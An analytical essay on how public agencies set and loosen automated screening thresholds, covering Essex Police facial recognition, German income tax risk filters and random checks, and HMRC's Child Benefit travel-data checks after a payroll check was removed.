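Essex Police said it would set its facial recognition threshold "at 0.6 or above" to treat groups equally. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* explains that this figure came from tests of another supplier's software. Scores from different algorithms aren't comparable, so the figure didn't apply to Essex's own system, which runs at 55 on a different scale. At that setting, the system found 89% of people in a laboratory test but only 50.7% in a trial with paid actors at real deployments, with very few false alerts in either. Essex paused its cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias.

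Live cameras and database searches may have ended up with such different thresholds because of who notices a mistake. A false live alert sends an officer to stop someone in the street, who objects at once and may sue. Shaun Thompson, a London campaigner against knife crime, is suing after officers held him for 30 minutes. In a database search, only the operator sees the wrong faces, and most of the people pictured never find out. Officers, however, notice whenever a high threshold leaves a search with no results.

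### What an inspector found and what journalists found

The SSA inspectors had the score, office and outcome of more than half a million claims, so they could count the people affected by the separate thresholds. Claimants could hardly have found this out, because SSA tells staff not to mention the fast track to claimants the model has selected unless they ask, and those it hasn't selected have no reason to ask. An office manager would have seen a sensible local workload, since the unfairness was visible only when offices were compared.

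The inspectors did not audit the model, and they recommended only that SSA keep monitoring and improving it. They probably didn't cause the main change, because SSA had adopted standard thresholds at the end of July 2011 and the inspection ran from October to January. However, the last local exceptions ended during the inspection.

In Britain, journalists found out what the police chiefs had decided and why. An analyst with only the search logs would have seen results fall sharply for a few weeks and then recover, and might have blamed a software fault. The documents did not show what happened to the extra candidates, so nobody can say how many people the reversal exposed to suspicion or how many offenders it helped to catch.

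Official disclosure was slower and less complete. When the Home Office published the test results in December 2025, its account of the police response covered training, guidance and equality assessments but did not mention the threshold, which police had raised and then lowered. The article appeared within about a week. In March 2026, the ICO's *why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* still dated the Home Office's discovery of the bias to the previous December, 15 months after police chiefs had heard of it. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics, responded to the results by calling for regulators to receive "prompt and relevant research data".

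HMICFRS confirmed the reversal in November 2026, two years after it happened. Its inspectors want police chiefs to set rules by the end of 2027 for recording the results of face searches. If the latest timetable holds, forces will be using the new software by then, so the records will come too late to show whether the old threshold was worth restoring.

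## The automated share of German income tax assessments

German tax offices have had to check their own automation since 2016, when a reform adapted tax law to computer processing. They must fully examine some returns that a computer picks at random. The federal government also tells members of parliament, when they ask, what percentage of income tax assessments were processed without an official. Outsiders can therefore follow the automated share over several years, which they can't do for Canadian visas, but they can't see the rules that determine it.

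### How a return gets past the filter

Germany's 16 states assess income tax using risk filters of a common design. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the Rhineland-Palatinate court of audit (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz), describes how they work. A program searches the data in a return for signs that the state might lose tax. If it finds none, the tax office can issue the assessment electronically without any official learning what the return contained. If it finds such a sign, such as a kind of income the taxpayer has never declared before or a figure far from last year's, it issues a hint. An official then opens the return, but has standing instructions to work through the hints and normally go no further.

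Suppose a teacher declares rent from a flat for the first time and also claims 230 journeys to a school that opens on about 190 days a year. The filter issues a hint about the rent. The official asks for the lease and corrects the rental income, but doesn't check the journeys because there was no hint about them. The official has followed instructions, and the office counts the return as handled by a person. The automated share includes only returns processed entirely without an official, so it understates how much of the tax base goes unchecked by officials.

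The filter works mainly with rules, so there is no single cut-off score to publish. Loosening it means dropping or relaxing a rule, for example by letting through a bigger change from last year's figure. Working groups of federal and state officials decide on such changes. German law forbids publishing details of the filter if that could endanger the uniform and lawful collection of tax, and the state auditors follow this restriction in their reports.

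Each taxpayer also has one of three risk classes. Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit (2022), a German campaign group for fair taxation, describes class 3 as the cases without a detected risk, which offices process almost entirely by computer. It says an algorithm sorts taxpayers by the size and variety of their income, their line of business and swings from year to year. However, according to Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021), officials normally assign the class, based on their own judgement of how likely the taxpayer is to cost the state money. The class affects how closely the office examines the next year's return.

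These classes become outdated. In the four offices that the auditors visited, 55% of the classes dated from before November 2015. Officials changed the class in 102 of the 1,906 assessments in which they were supposed to reconsider it. The state's tax authority replied that taxpayers are usually either trustworthy or not, and that this seldom changes. That may be true of most people, but officials don't have to record that they reconsidered a class, so the authority can't tell whether they reviewed an unchanged class or skipped the check.

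As a remedy, the auditors proposed that the computer eventually assign the classes. To classify a taxpayer properly, an official has to look at the whole file over several years, and the filter is meant to spare officials that work. A year earlier, the auditors had demanded more human work on the randomly chosen returns. The two demands are compatible, since officials could use the hours they now spend on classes for full examinations.

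### From 3.5% to 16.7%

Germans call the automated share the *Autofallquote*. The figures for 2016 and 2019 come from a government answer that Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit cites. Those for 2022 to 2024 come from the federal government's (Bundesregierung) *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025), a reply to questions from the Left party. Its earlier reply, *Leitungsfähigkeit der Finanz- und Steuerverwaltungen* (2024), gives the caseload and staff numbers up to 2023. The last column is calculated from the others.

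| Year | Automated share | Income tax cases | Tax office staff (full-time equivalent) | Cases per worker that the filter did not pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.5% | – | – | – |
| 2019 | 10% | 29.6 million | 96,906 | 275 |
| 2022 | 12.9% | 31.6 million | 97,603 | 282 |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 32.3 million | 97,350 | 284 |
| 2024 | 16.7% | – | 96,901 | about 277, if the caseload stayed level |
| 2025, Baden-Württemberg only | 18% | – | – | – |

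The automated share rose by about two percentage points a year until 2019, by one point a year from 2019 to 2022, by 1.4 points in 2023 and by 2.4 points in 2024. The federal government publishes only national totals because it needs the states' consent to release their individual figures. Baden-Württemberg's 18% is a figure for one state, so it can't be used to extend the national series. A state that automates more than average would have reached 18% before the country as a whole, and outsiders can't tell whether Baden-Württemberg is such a state.

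Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026) prints questions from Social Democrat members of the state parliament and the finance ministry's reply. The members had understood the finance minister, Danyal Bayaz, to say in a talk that AI already processed 18% of returns. The ministry replied that AI processed none, and that the 18% were returns in which the risk filter had found no reason to involve an official. Staff used AI only for research, summaries and translation. The members had also asked for yearly figures from 2022 to 2024, but only for returns processed by AI, so the ministry didn't supply the automated share for those years.

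The ministry's reply also shows that taxpayers learn little about automated processing, since it refers them to a general notice on the tax offices' websites. They can't refuse the processing, because the tax authorities rely on a legal duty rather than consent.

### Targets for speed, none for automation

The federal finance ministry and the states agree on yearly targets for how the states enforce tax law. For 2025 they agreed on 153 target values in eight areas of work. None concerns the automated share, though a state could still set its own target internally. The government was less open about these agreements in 2024, when it declined to give details of targets for business audits because the states hadn't consented.

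The targets for income tax are about speed. All 16 states agreed to finish a set percentage of returns from the tax year two years earlier, ranging from 85% in the Saarland to 96% in North Rhine-Westphalia. Several also agreed on an average processing time, mostly between 47 and 65 days. Officials spend no time on a return that passes the filter, so a higher automated share helps a state meet all of these targets. No target covers the error rate in the returns that pass, so, as in the English health service, meeting the targets doesn't show that the work is done well.

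The targets for business audits work against random checking more directly. Several states agreed on targets for the share of audits that find little or nothing. To meet them, auditors have reason to choose suspicious businesses, which makes sense for collecting money but doesn't show how many unsuspicious businesses are in order. These targets don't apply to the assessment of returns in the office, but they suggest that the administration regards a check that finds little or nothing as wasted.

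Tax offices are under pressure to process returns quickly. According to the Thüringer Finanzministerium's *Bilanz der Thüringer Finanzämter 2025*, employees' returns in the eastern state of Thuringia took an average of 41.4 days in 2025, 5.9 days longer than the year before. The ministry blames the extended Covid filing deadlines, which made returns arrive in bunches. The same offices were also implementing a property tax reform and dealt with almost 28,000 objections to it.

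### Better filter, better data or too few people?

The federal government can't say why the share rose, because the states send it yearly statistics without the causes of any change (Bundesregierung, *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2022*, 2023). The published numbers still allow some rough tests.

The rise in the automated share fits the growth in workload surprisingly well. Between 2019 and 2023, the number of income tax cases per worker rose by 8%, from 306 to 331, but the number per worker that the filter didn't pass rose by only 3%. The federal government expected no growth in cases for 2024. If it was right, that second number fell almost to its 2019 level that year. The capacity rule would produce this pattern.

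The timing fits as well. The average processing time fell from 53 days in 2019 to 45 in 2021, when fewer people filed because of Covid extensions. It then rose to 56 days in 2023, the longest since at least 2017, and the table's largest yearly rise in the automated share followed. But this is one episode, and the government attributes the swing in processing times mainly to the filing deadlines.

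There are several reasons not to trust the match too far. The staff figures include business auditors and people who collect overdue tax. The number of cases kept rising in 2020 and 2021 although fewer people filed, so it probably reflects registered taxpayers more than returns that officials worked on. The cause may also run the other way, because a state has less reason to fill vacancies if the filter passes more returns every year. Tax offices had about 6,900 vacancies in 2024. But the states had budgeted for more people. Posts rose from 109,060 in 2017 to 110,752 in 2023, while the working staff shrank by 1,300. Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit reports that states are training far more recruits than before but often still not replacing everyone who retires.

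Electronic filing probably made much of the long-term increase in the automated share possible, because the filter can only search data the computer holds. The share of income tax returns filed electronically rose from 71% in 2017 to 83% in 2023, according to the 2024 reply. The 2025 reply gives lower figures for the same years, such as 78.8% for 2023, but a similar rise of about two points a year. Such a steady rise can't by itself explain why the automated share grew faster in 2024.

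The filter now also covers more kinds of return. Business income was added in 2010 and 2011, when computers couldn't yet analyse balance sheets. Businesses now generally submit their accounts electronically, and these go through their own filters. The states have also adopted more of their joint tax software. Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit cites the federal court of audit's finding that only 189 of 364 finished products were in use in every state in mid-2019. By 2023, 291 of 383 were. Each of these changes could raise the automated share without anyone relaxing a rule.

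A fourth possibility is that the offices received more simple returns while the filter stayed the same. The government attributes the growth in cases to more people in employment and more pensioners whose income the offices have to assess. Many of these returns are presumably simple. From 2019 to 2023 the caseload grew by 2.6 million and the number of automated cases by about 1.6 million. If a little over six in ten of the additional cases were simple enough to pass the 2019 filter, they would account for the whole rise in automated cases.

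The published figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations, but the states could do so by running a sample of 2019 returns through the 2024 filter. If it passed many more of them than the 2019 filter did, the rules had loosened or improved, and the next step would be to check whether the additional returns contained more errors. The concern about staffing is old. The Bundesrechnungshof's *Bericht nach § 99 der Bundeshaushaltsordnung über den Vollzug der Steuergesetze* (2012), a special report to parliament by the federal court of audit on the taxation of employees, already examined staff numbers alongside the number of returns.

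### Twenty-six thousand checks

Officials are supposed to answer that question about errors through the statutory random check. A filter must select enough returns at random, and officials must examine these in full rather than checking only the hints. Rhineland-Palatinate cut its quota from 3% of returns to 2%, the figure in the other states, starting with the 2018 tax year. Its offices make more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so the number of random checks fell from about 39,000 to 26,000.

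By the definitions used here this was a loosening, and a deliberate one. Statistically it cost very little. If a share p of returns contains an error, the chance that n checks find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives a simple rule:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3/n

If none of the 26,000 checks found an error, the error rate would almost certainly be below 3/26,000, or about one return in 8,700. With 39,000 checks, the limit would be one in 13,000. Either limit would be far more precise than a tax office needs.

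Only some of the random checks reveal what the filter misses, because most randomly chosen returns would have gone to an official anyway. At an automated share of 10%, the filter would have passed about 2,600 of the 26,000 returns. If none of those had an error, the limit on the error rate would be about one in 870, which is still very low.

All this assumes that an official who examines a return containing an error finds it. In the following invented example, 10% of the returns that the filter would pass contain an error.

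| Returns checked | Errors that officials catch | Errors found | Estimated error rate | Margin of sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,600 | All | 260 | 10% | 8.8% to 11.2% |
| 2,600 | Half | 130 | 5% | 4.2% to 5.8% |
| 3,900 | Half | 195 | 5% | 4.3% to 5.7% |
| 2,600 | One in five | 52 | 2% | 1.5% to 2.5% |
| 500 | All | 50 | 10% | 7.4% to 12.6% |

Five hundred thorough checks give a better estimate than 3,900 quick ones, because officials who miss half of the errors halve the estimate. Going back to the 3% quota (third row) wouldn't help, since more shallow checks would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong number. The margin of error in the last column measures only sampling error, so it can be small even when the estimate is badly wrong.

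### What the auditors found in Rhineland-Palatinate

The court of audit examined 1,164 income tax assessments in four local tax offices, including 488 from the random selection. It found deficiencies in 293 of the 488 (60%). The auditors could see no difference in scope or depth between the officials' work on the randomly selected returns and their work on returns where they only had to deal with individual hints.

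The auditors counted a deficiency if an official had applied the law wrongly, with an actual or possible effect on the tax, or had not clarified the facts sufficiently. Some assessments in the second group may have been correct, so the 60% is not an error rate. The four offices may also not be typical of the state. Across the 488 assessments, the offices had set the tax more than €175,000 too low on balance, about €360 per assessment, and had not adequately checked a further €2.1 million of income and deductions.

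Nearly all of the mistakes favoured the taxpayer, with more than €184,000 in tax undercharged and only about €9,000 overcharged. Dana loses money when nobody at the benefit office reads the file, but when a tax office mostly accepts what people declare, the treasury and taxpayers who declare everything lose out. People who have paid too little won't appeal, so appeals can't reveal these errors.

Officials made enquiries in only one in five randomly selected cases. They often skipped simple checks, such as the distance from home to work or the number of working days in the year, even when the figures looked doubtful. Taxpayers must keep most receipts but no longer have to send them with their returns, so an official usually has to write and ask for them to examine a return fully. Without them, the official has little to examine except the data the filter has already searched.

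This resembles automation bias, but a more ordinary explanation may be enough. On 98 returns out of 100, officials are expected to deal with the system's hints and leave the rest. On the other two, the same officials, with the same caseload, are expected to look beyond the hints. The national rules require only a deeper examination of these returns, without defining it. The state's own instructions called for a comprehensive check suited to the individual case, which an official in a hurry can interpret in almost any way.

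The state's tax authority answered that officials had handled most of the audited returns before a round of training. It had since explained to staff that random cases serve both quality control and deterrence, and that they should not set their own minimum amount for pursuing an issue. It cited a rise in the share of random cases in which officials changed something as evidence of improvement.

That is reasonable though limited evidence, and it exposes another difficulty. If training raises the share of errors that officials catch from half to three-quarters, the measured error rate rises by half even though the filter is as good as before. An office comparing the two years would conclude that the filter had got worse. If officials instead become busier and check less, the filter appears to improve. Random-check results can be used to track the system over time only if the checks stay equally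 thorough.

Besides training, the auditors asked for written rules requiring officials to request the necessary documents and record their reasoning, and forbidding them to apply minimum amounts or accept a claim merely because it is "credible and plausible". The authority agreed to review its instructions. It declined the auditors' request that heads of section sign off random cases, saying that this didn't fit a new sign-off system that the federal government and the states were developing.

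### Errors that raise no hint

An incorrect return can pass the filter for two reasons. The rules may not cover the error, as with the teacher's journeys if no rule compares them with the school calendar. Or a rule may exist, but the data may be in the wrong place. The Rhineland-Palatinate auditors found that offices had not recorded the taxpayer's figures correctly in almost 40% of the cases they examined. Figures were often under the wrong code. Sometimes the same item appeared under different codes in successive years, which defeats a rule that looks for large changes. The auditors concluded that wrong data disable essential functions of the filter. The authority replied that scanning had greatly reduced manual entry and that it would remind tax advisers to fill in returns properly.

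Officials had also overwritten taxpayers' figures without marking the change. The authority measures the filter partly by how often officials depart from the declared figures, which is the tax equivalent of an override rate. If the original figure is no longer on file, the computer detects no departure, so the statistics could omit even errors that officials had found and corrected.

These records also matter outside the state, because the working groups that change the filter's rules use evaluations from the states, and most of Rhineland-Palatinate's evaluations rest on the random cases. The state mainly measured the average extra tax that these cases brought in. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz objected that an average gives little information about why an assessment changed, and asked for a detailed study of enough individual cases. It also warned that the working groups couldn't be sure of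 having reliable data for national decisions. The authority disagreed that its evaluations were inadequate.

If shallow checks find few errors, the working groups may reasonably conclude that a rule is unnecessary and relax it. More returns would then pass, and only further shallow checks could catch their errors. None of the auditors has shown that this has happened.

### Bavaria, Berlin and the replies

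The Rhineland-Palatinate auditors noted that their findings matched those of auditors in Bavaria and Berlin. In 2019, Berlin's court of audit had reported considerable shortcomings in how the city's tax offices used the filter, and a high risk of lost tax as a result. Bavaria's court of audit had looked in 2018 at businesses that use simple cash accounts. According to Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit's summary of its findings, officials had not sufficiently established the facts in an average of 57% of the cases that the filter flagged between 2013 and 2015.

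The Bavarian auditors found weak checking even where the filter had flagged what officials should look at. They also identified a plausible cause. Missing data led the filter to issue hints in well over half of the cases, often wrongly, and officials who repeatedly find nothing wrong have reason to expect the same in the next file. Tax officials' unions and tax advisers complain that the checks have become formulaic.

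A tax office could reduce such false alarms by loosening the filter, and officials might then check the remaining hints more carefully. The benefit depends on how many of the dropped hints were false alarms, which offices can learn only from cases that someone has examined properly.

The Bavarian parliament later asked the state government to correct the defects in the filter, push for the software projects that evaluate it to get higher priority, and reconsider the risk classes. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer*, by the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, reproduces the finance ministry's reply of November 2022. The ministry had considered special quality-assurance teams for the random cases but decided against them because no state had evidence that such teams improved the work.

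The Rhineland-Palatinate report mentions a survey among the courts of audit, which found that some states involve quality-assurance units, require a superior's signature or have a second person look at the file. The Bavarian ministry may be right that nobody has shown a benefit, but that is a poor reason to stop, since the ministry could have produced the evidence itself. It could give a team half of one year's random cases, leave the rest with the ordinary officials and have outside examiners rework a few hundred from each half.

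### Fewer checks, done properly

If a full examination takes two hours on average, including letters to taxpayers, examining 26,000 returns would take 52,000 hours a year, the work of more than 30 people. Ordinary checks of a quarter of an hour each would take 6,500 hours. If a tax authority officially requires full examinations but employs only enough staff for ordinary checks, its staff will do ordinary checks.

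In the same 6,500 hours, the authority could examine about 3,250 returns thoroughly. If it drew them evenly from all returns, only about 325 would be ones the filter would have passed, and a 10% error rate among those would have a margin of error of more than three percentage points either way. If it instead drew half of the sample from returns the filter is about to pass, it would examine about 1,600 of them, and the margin would shrink to about one and a half points. The law requires a sufficient number of random cases, and Rhineland-Palatinate's two quotas show that the states have had some freedom in choosing the percentage.

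The objection to making fewer random checks is that they would deter less. A taxpayer's chance of a random check each year is one in 50 at a quota of 2%, and would be one in 400 at 3,250 checks. But a check deters only if the taxpayer notices it or expects it to find something. When officials ask no questions in four random cases out of five, most of the people they select never know they were checked.

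The authority could also keep all 26,000 checks and have an independent team redo 500 of them from scratch. It could then correct its estimate for the errors that officials miss, as a benefit agency could with old claims whose errors it knows. The state's auditors have already done most of the work needed for this correction by reworking 488 random cases. They published the number of deficient assessments, but not the share of errors that officials had caught, which the correction requires.

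The risk team would have to find the time. Rhineland-Palatinate's auditors mention that the state had reduced the number of staff who look after the filter. Cutting that team has no effect on processing times, so the reduction would not show in any of the yearly targets.

### The AI module in North Rhine-Westphalia

Since May 2025 North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, has been testing an AI module that is meant to find returns needing no check. The existing filter passes a return if it triggers none of the filter's rules. A trained model could also pass a return that a rule would have stopped, because similar returns turned out to be correct. If it does so accurately, officials make fewer unnecessary checks, taxpayers get their refunds sooner and the rise in the automated share is justified. Such a module would be especially useful to the state because it has the highest completion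 target in the country.

Whether this works depends on how the developers know that the similar returns were in order. A model of this kind normally learns from past assessments, where a return usually counts as sound if the official changed nothing. In a system built on hints, an unchanged return shows only that the official found nothing wrong in the places the hints mentioned. This is an unusual form of the selective labels problem, because the office has an official's decision on every one of these returns, but officials examined only parts of them.

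Suppose that 10% of one type of return contain an error and officials find half of these, so the recorded error rate is 5%. If the state allows up to 6% errors among automated returns, the module will pass all returns of that type, although their true error rate is 10%. Later random checks of the same depth will again find errors in about 5% of them, which will appear to confirm the decision.

The auditors' findings come from other states, and North Rhine-Westphalia's random checks may be better. The state could find out at little expense during the test period. It could let the module mark returns without acting on the marks, and have a separate team request receipts and examine 1,000 of the returns the module would have passed, without knowing what the module had decided. If the team found no errors, the true error rate would probably be below about 0.3%. If it found 60, the rate would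 probably be between 4.5% and 7.5%, and the state could compare that with the rate among returns that the old filter passes today.

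## Staff checks removed: UK Child Benefit, Australian welfare debts and Michigan unemployment claims

A trial like North Rhine-Westphalia's protects people only if the agency then runs the system it tested. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, piloted a new fraud check on Child Benefit in 2024 and dropped one of the pilot's staff checks when it expanded the scheme in 2025. Within three months it had stopped payments to almost 24,000 families, most of whom were entitled to the money. Australia and Michigan had earlier removed more of the human work from similar schemes and did far more damage.

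Each agency compared two sets of records by a fixed rule and treated a mismatch as suspicious. These cases show one of the four ways review can shrink, in which the agency removes a check and leaves the threshold alone. They can't show another, in which an agency lowers a cut-off score under pressure, because none of these agencies used a learned confidence score. They are much better documented than most threshold changes because official inquiries established when each agency removed the check and how many people this affected.

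### A pilot with a payroll check

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who must normally live in the UK. A parent can claim for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so a family that moves abroad without telling HMRC can collect the money for years. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reports in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) that HMRC hoped to use Home Office records of international travel to find these families.

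For the pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office identified 4,262 who appeared to have left by air and stayed away for at least 12 weeks. Its travel records are poor evidence of where someone lives. They come mainly from the passenger details that airlines submit before departure, so they include people who cancelled or missed the flight. The pilot used only flight records, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry appeared to have emigrated. People could also return unrecorded across the land border between Ireland and Northern Ireland, where nobody checks passports. The Home Office told HMRC that the data could be used to start an enquiry but not to settle where a person lived.

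HMRC therefore assigned experienced staff to look up each person in PAYE, the payroll tax system, for signs of continuing work in the UK. This took judgement, since an occupational pension can resemble a wage, and a company director may be on a UK payroll while living elsewhere. The payroll check removed 527 people, or 12% of the matches, before HMRC contacted anyone. Other checks removed 79. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656, stopped their payments immediately and asked for proof of residence. It found 61% of them ineligible, compared with about half in its other Child Benefit enquiries.

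| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by a payroll check | 527 (13%), before payments stopped | 5,327 (22%), after payments stopped |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The National Audit Office counts the payroll cases in both columns to make them comparable, which lowers the pilot's figure from 61% to 54%. For a family whose payment has stopped, the relevant comparison is 61% with 38%. HMRC had justified stopping payments before asking any questions by citing the pilot's high rate of ineligible claims. That rate depended partly on the payroll check, so removing the check weakened the case for suspending payments first.

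### A workshop in May 2025

HMRC had planned to staff the expanded scheme with people from its tax credits work, who knew how to investigate claims. They weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff and decided that the payroll check was too complicated for them. At a workshop in May 2025, operations, analysis and policy staff agreed to move the check to the end of the process, after a family had already lost its payments. This is an unusual form of throughput pressure, because the 2024 budget had funded 180 more staff but HMRC didn't have the right people when the expanded scheme started.

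The same workshop approved a form with 73 questions, up from 14 in the pilot, for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area. HMRC had not tested the longer form, and believes that most of the families received it.

Nobody senior approved either change. HMRC's internal auditors found in December 2025 that the scheme had no single accountable owner and no forum responsible for approving the move from pilot to routine operation. According to HMRC, staff had felt empowered to decide at working level. They did not formally assess how removing the check would affect claimants.

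A cross-government board that had approved the pilot considered the expansion that summer and recommended the scheme, which received final approval in July, two months after the workshop. The board had judged the scheme on results from a process that HMRC no longer intended to use, but HMRC didn't tell the board about the missing check. HMRC regarded the check as an internal matter that arose after the data had been shared, and the National Audit Office agrees that no rule required HMRC to report process changes made after the pilot. The board says it would expect to hear about major ones.

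The change would not have shown up in the written agreements with the Home Office. The published text of HMRC's *Data Usage Agreement*, which covered the pilot, does not mention a payroll check. HMRC's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), which took effect in July 2025, lets the two departments make technical changes without a formal review if the changes make the data exchange more efficient, and it requires a review only once a year.

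The search period for absences changed without anyone deciding to change it. The pilot covered the previous 12 months, while the rollout covered five years. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the proportion of claimants the Home Office matched, which might have revealed the change, stayed about the same. Of everything that went wrong, this comes closest to a threshold drifting unnoticed.

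Mark Toal, a nurse in Belfast, lost Child Benefit in October 2025 because of a family holiday in England in 2022, according to The Irish Times' *Northern Irish parents have child support payments frozen in error* (2025). The family had travelled through Dublin Airport, where flights were cheaper. The pilot's one-year limit would have excluded the trip. Toal told the Belfast news site The Detail that he had worked in the same job since 2016, so a payroll check would probably have cleared him too. The Detail's *HMRC crackdown wrongly targets Northern Irish families using Dublin Airport* (2025) reported that HMRC asked for the boarding passes.

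### How HMRC found out

HMRC opened between 200 and 450 enquiries a week in August and early September, then scaled up sharply.

| Week beginning (2025) | New enquiries | Open enquiries | Calls from claimants | Calls as a share of open enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August | 312 | 871 | 85 | 10% |
| 8 September | 268 | 1,755 | 141 | 8% |
| 15 September | 1,438 | 3,038 | 132 | 4% |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 8,668 | 1,131 | 13% |
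| 13 October | 4,599 | 16,850 | 2,156 | 13% |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 21,769 | 2,798 | 13% |
| 3 November | 0 | 15,015 | 2,803 | 19% |

The calls were an ambiguous warning sign. HMRC expected more of them as it opened more enquiries, and the rate in mid-August, when nobody was worried, was not much lower than in October. Complaints about Child Benefit checks didn't rise. The other figures HMRC tracked were the numbers of compliant and non-compliant claims and the money saved. It had no direct measures or targets for how claimants experienced the process.

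HMRC realised in mid-October that the missing check was leading it to investigate the wrong people, and it told ministers late that month, according to *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2026), a written answer from the responsible minister. It still opened more enquiries in the week of 20 October than in any other. Journalists were asking questions by then. The BBC's *'Flawed' HMRC system stops hundreds of child benefit payments* credits The Detail with the first report, and The Irish Times covered the story on 26 October. HMRC decided to restore the payroll check on 29 October, according to the Treasury's *Child Benefit* (2025).

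By The Detail's own account, HMRC changed nothing until the press reported the problem. The dates don't show whether this is right, because the calls, letters from members of Parliament and journalists' questions all reached HMRC within about two weeks. But claimants supplied the evidence, directly or through others, and none of it came from HMRC's own checks.

HMRC's data protection assessment, quoted in The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*, had rated the risk of wrongly flagging families as "remote" and "tolerable", and the harm as minimal. HMRC relied on weekly meetings to spot problems and halt the scheme if necessary.

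### The warning in the pilot

The pilot had already shown a high error rate in Northern Ireland. The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate* reports that the travel data flagged 129 families there, of whom only 28 had left. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told MPs that there may have been too few Northern Irish cases for the problem to become apparent, according to the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026).

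That defence is wrong, because the sample was large enough to reveal the problem. Across the UK, 46% of the pilot's flags were wrong. At that rate, about 59 of the region's 129 flags would have been wrong, give or take 11. The actual number was 101, far more than chance would plausibly produce. But somebody had to break the results down by region and ask why one was so different. Advice NI, a charity that HMRC funds to give independent tax and benefits advice, says it would have explained the reason, but nobody consulted it.

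HMRC had another chance to catch the problem when it expanded the scheme in mid-September, having opened only about 2,000 enquiries. If one experienced officer had run the old payroll check on a random 200 of them, about 44 of the claimants would probably have turned out to have UK jobs, judging by the 22% that HMRC's simplified check later cleared. The pilot team had just 15 investigators, according to Dunton (2025) in *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*, but could have checked the 200 cases in a few days. If HMRC had stopped at that point, roughly 13,000 entitled families would have kept their payments.

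### What the missing check does and doesn't explain

The payroll check alone would not have prevented most of the wrongful suspensions. By April 2026, HMRC had cleared 14,156 families in the rollout, 5,327 of them (38%) through the restored check. The check would have caught a somewhat higher share, because some employed parents had already proved their case by phone or post before HMRC ran it. But many claimants are self-employed or out of work and don't appear on a payroll. In the pilot, HMRC used the check but still stopped payments to 1,411 entitled families, nearly three-quarters of those whom the travel data had wrongly flagged. The National Audit Office says in its press summary that "over 8000" eligible claimants lost payments in the rollout, which seems to leave out those whose payments were restored through the payroll check.

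The 38% figure is also rough, with errors in both directions. Once the scheme was in trouble, HMRC let families confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so it probably cleared some who had emigrated. It also treats people who don't reply as having left, though some may have moved house or been unable to face the form. The share of closed cases that it called ineligible rose from 8% in December to 41% in February, as it closed the files of people who hadn't answered. In the pilot, about 14% of the ineligible findings were later overturned on appeal, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

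For months HMRC couldn't give Parliament consistent figures. Its chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told the Treasury Committee in January 2026 that 17,048 families had been confirmed as eligible by the end of December. A later HMRC table puts that number at 12,800. HMRC also reported 346 cases in Northern Ireland, then corrected this to about 800. According to the latest figures, in a letter published by UK Parliament, 744 of the 826 Northern Irish families were entitled to the benefit, so the travel data were wrong in about 90% of cases there.

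### HMRC's defence

Marks apologised for HMRC's removal of the check and called it the wrong judgement. He described it as an attempt to "streamline" a growing operation, with employment still to be checked before any final decision. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it removed the check because the available staff couldn't do it.

HMRC also points out that staff opened every enquiry, suspended every payment and ended every claim. The automated share was zero throughout by the definitions used here. But the person who stopped Toal's payments had little evidence except the travel match, so human involvement at that point did not protect claimants.

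HMRC's better arguments concern the scheme as a whole. Overpayments cost about £270 million a year, and unreported moves abroad are a leading cause. Without travel data, HMRC would have to ask 6.9 million families to prove regularly that they still live in the UK, which would burden far more people than it would catch. Even the botched rollout identified about 9,300 ineligible claims and saved an estimated £60 million. HMRC refunded the missing payments, changed its process within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble, and by April 2026 had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people.

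The last figure is a weak measure of harm, since claimants had to ask for compensation and show a loss. The other points are fair, and the National Audit Office wants HMRC to keep trying new methods. They support using travel data, but not stopping the payments before anyone had checked payroll records.

### Fifty cases a week

HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October 2025 and ran a simplified payroll check on every open case by 14 November. It restarted enquiries in March 2026. Staff now do the payroll check first, and a family has a month to answer before its payments stop. HMRC asks for two pieces of evidence instead of four. The Home Office's data cover ferries and the Channel Tunnel as well as flights, and HMRC leaves out people in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland.

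HMRC also capped new enquiries at 50 a week, compared with more than 5,000 at the peak, and raised the cap to 100 in the second half of April. A separate team checked how staff had handled every case, and others phoned families to ask whether they had understood the letter. At 50 cases a week, a mistake like the one in 2025 would have affected a few hundred families before anyone noticed. Unlike a list of extra checks, the cap limits the harm from faults that nobody has thought of.

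By 27 July 2026 HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries, so weekly numbers must have risen far above 100 during the summer. Almost half of the first 650 closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. The higher share is encouraging, but it could still change, because the first rollout's percentage moved considerably as cases closed.

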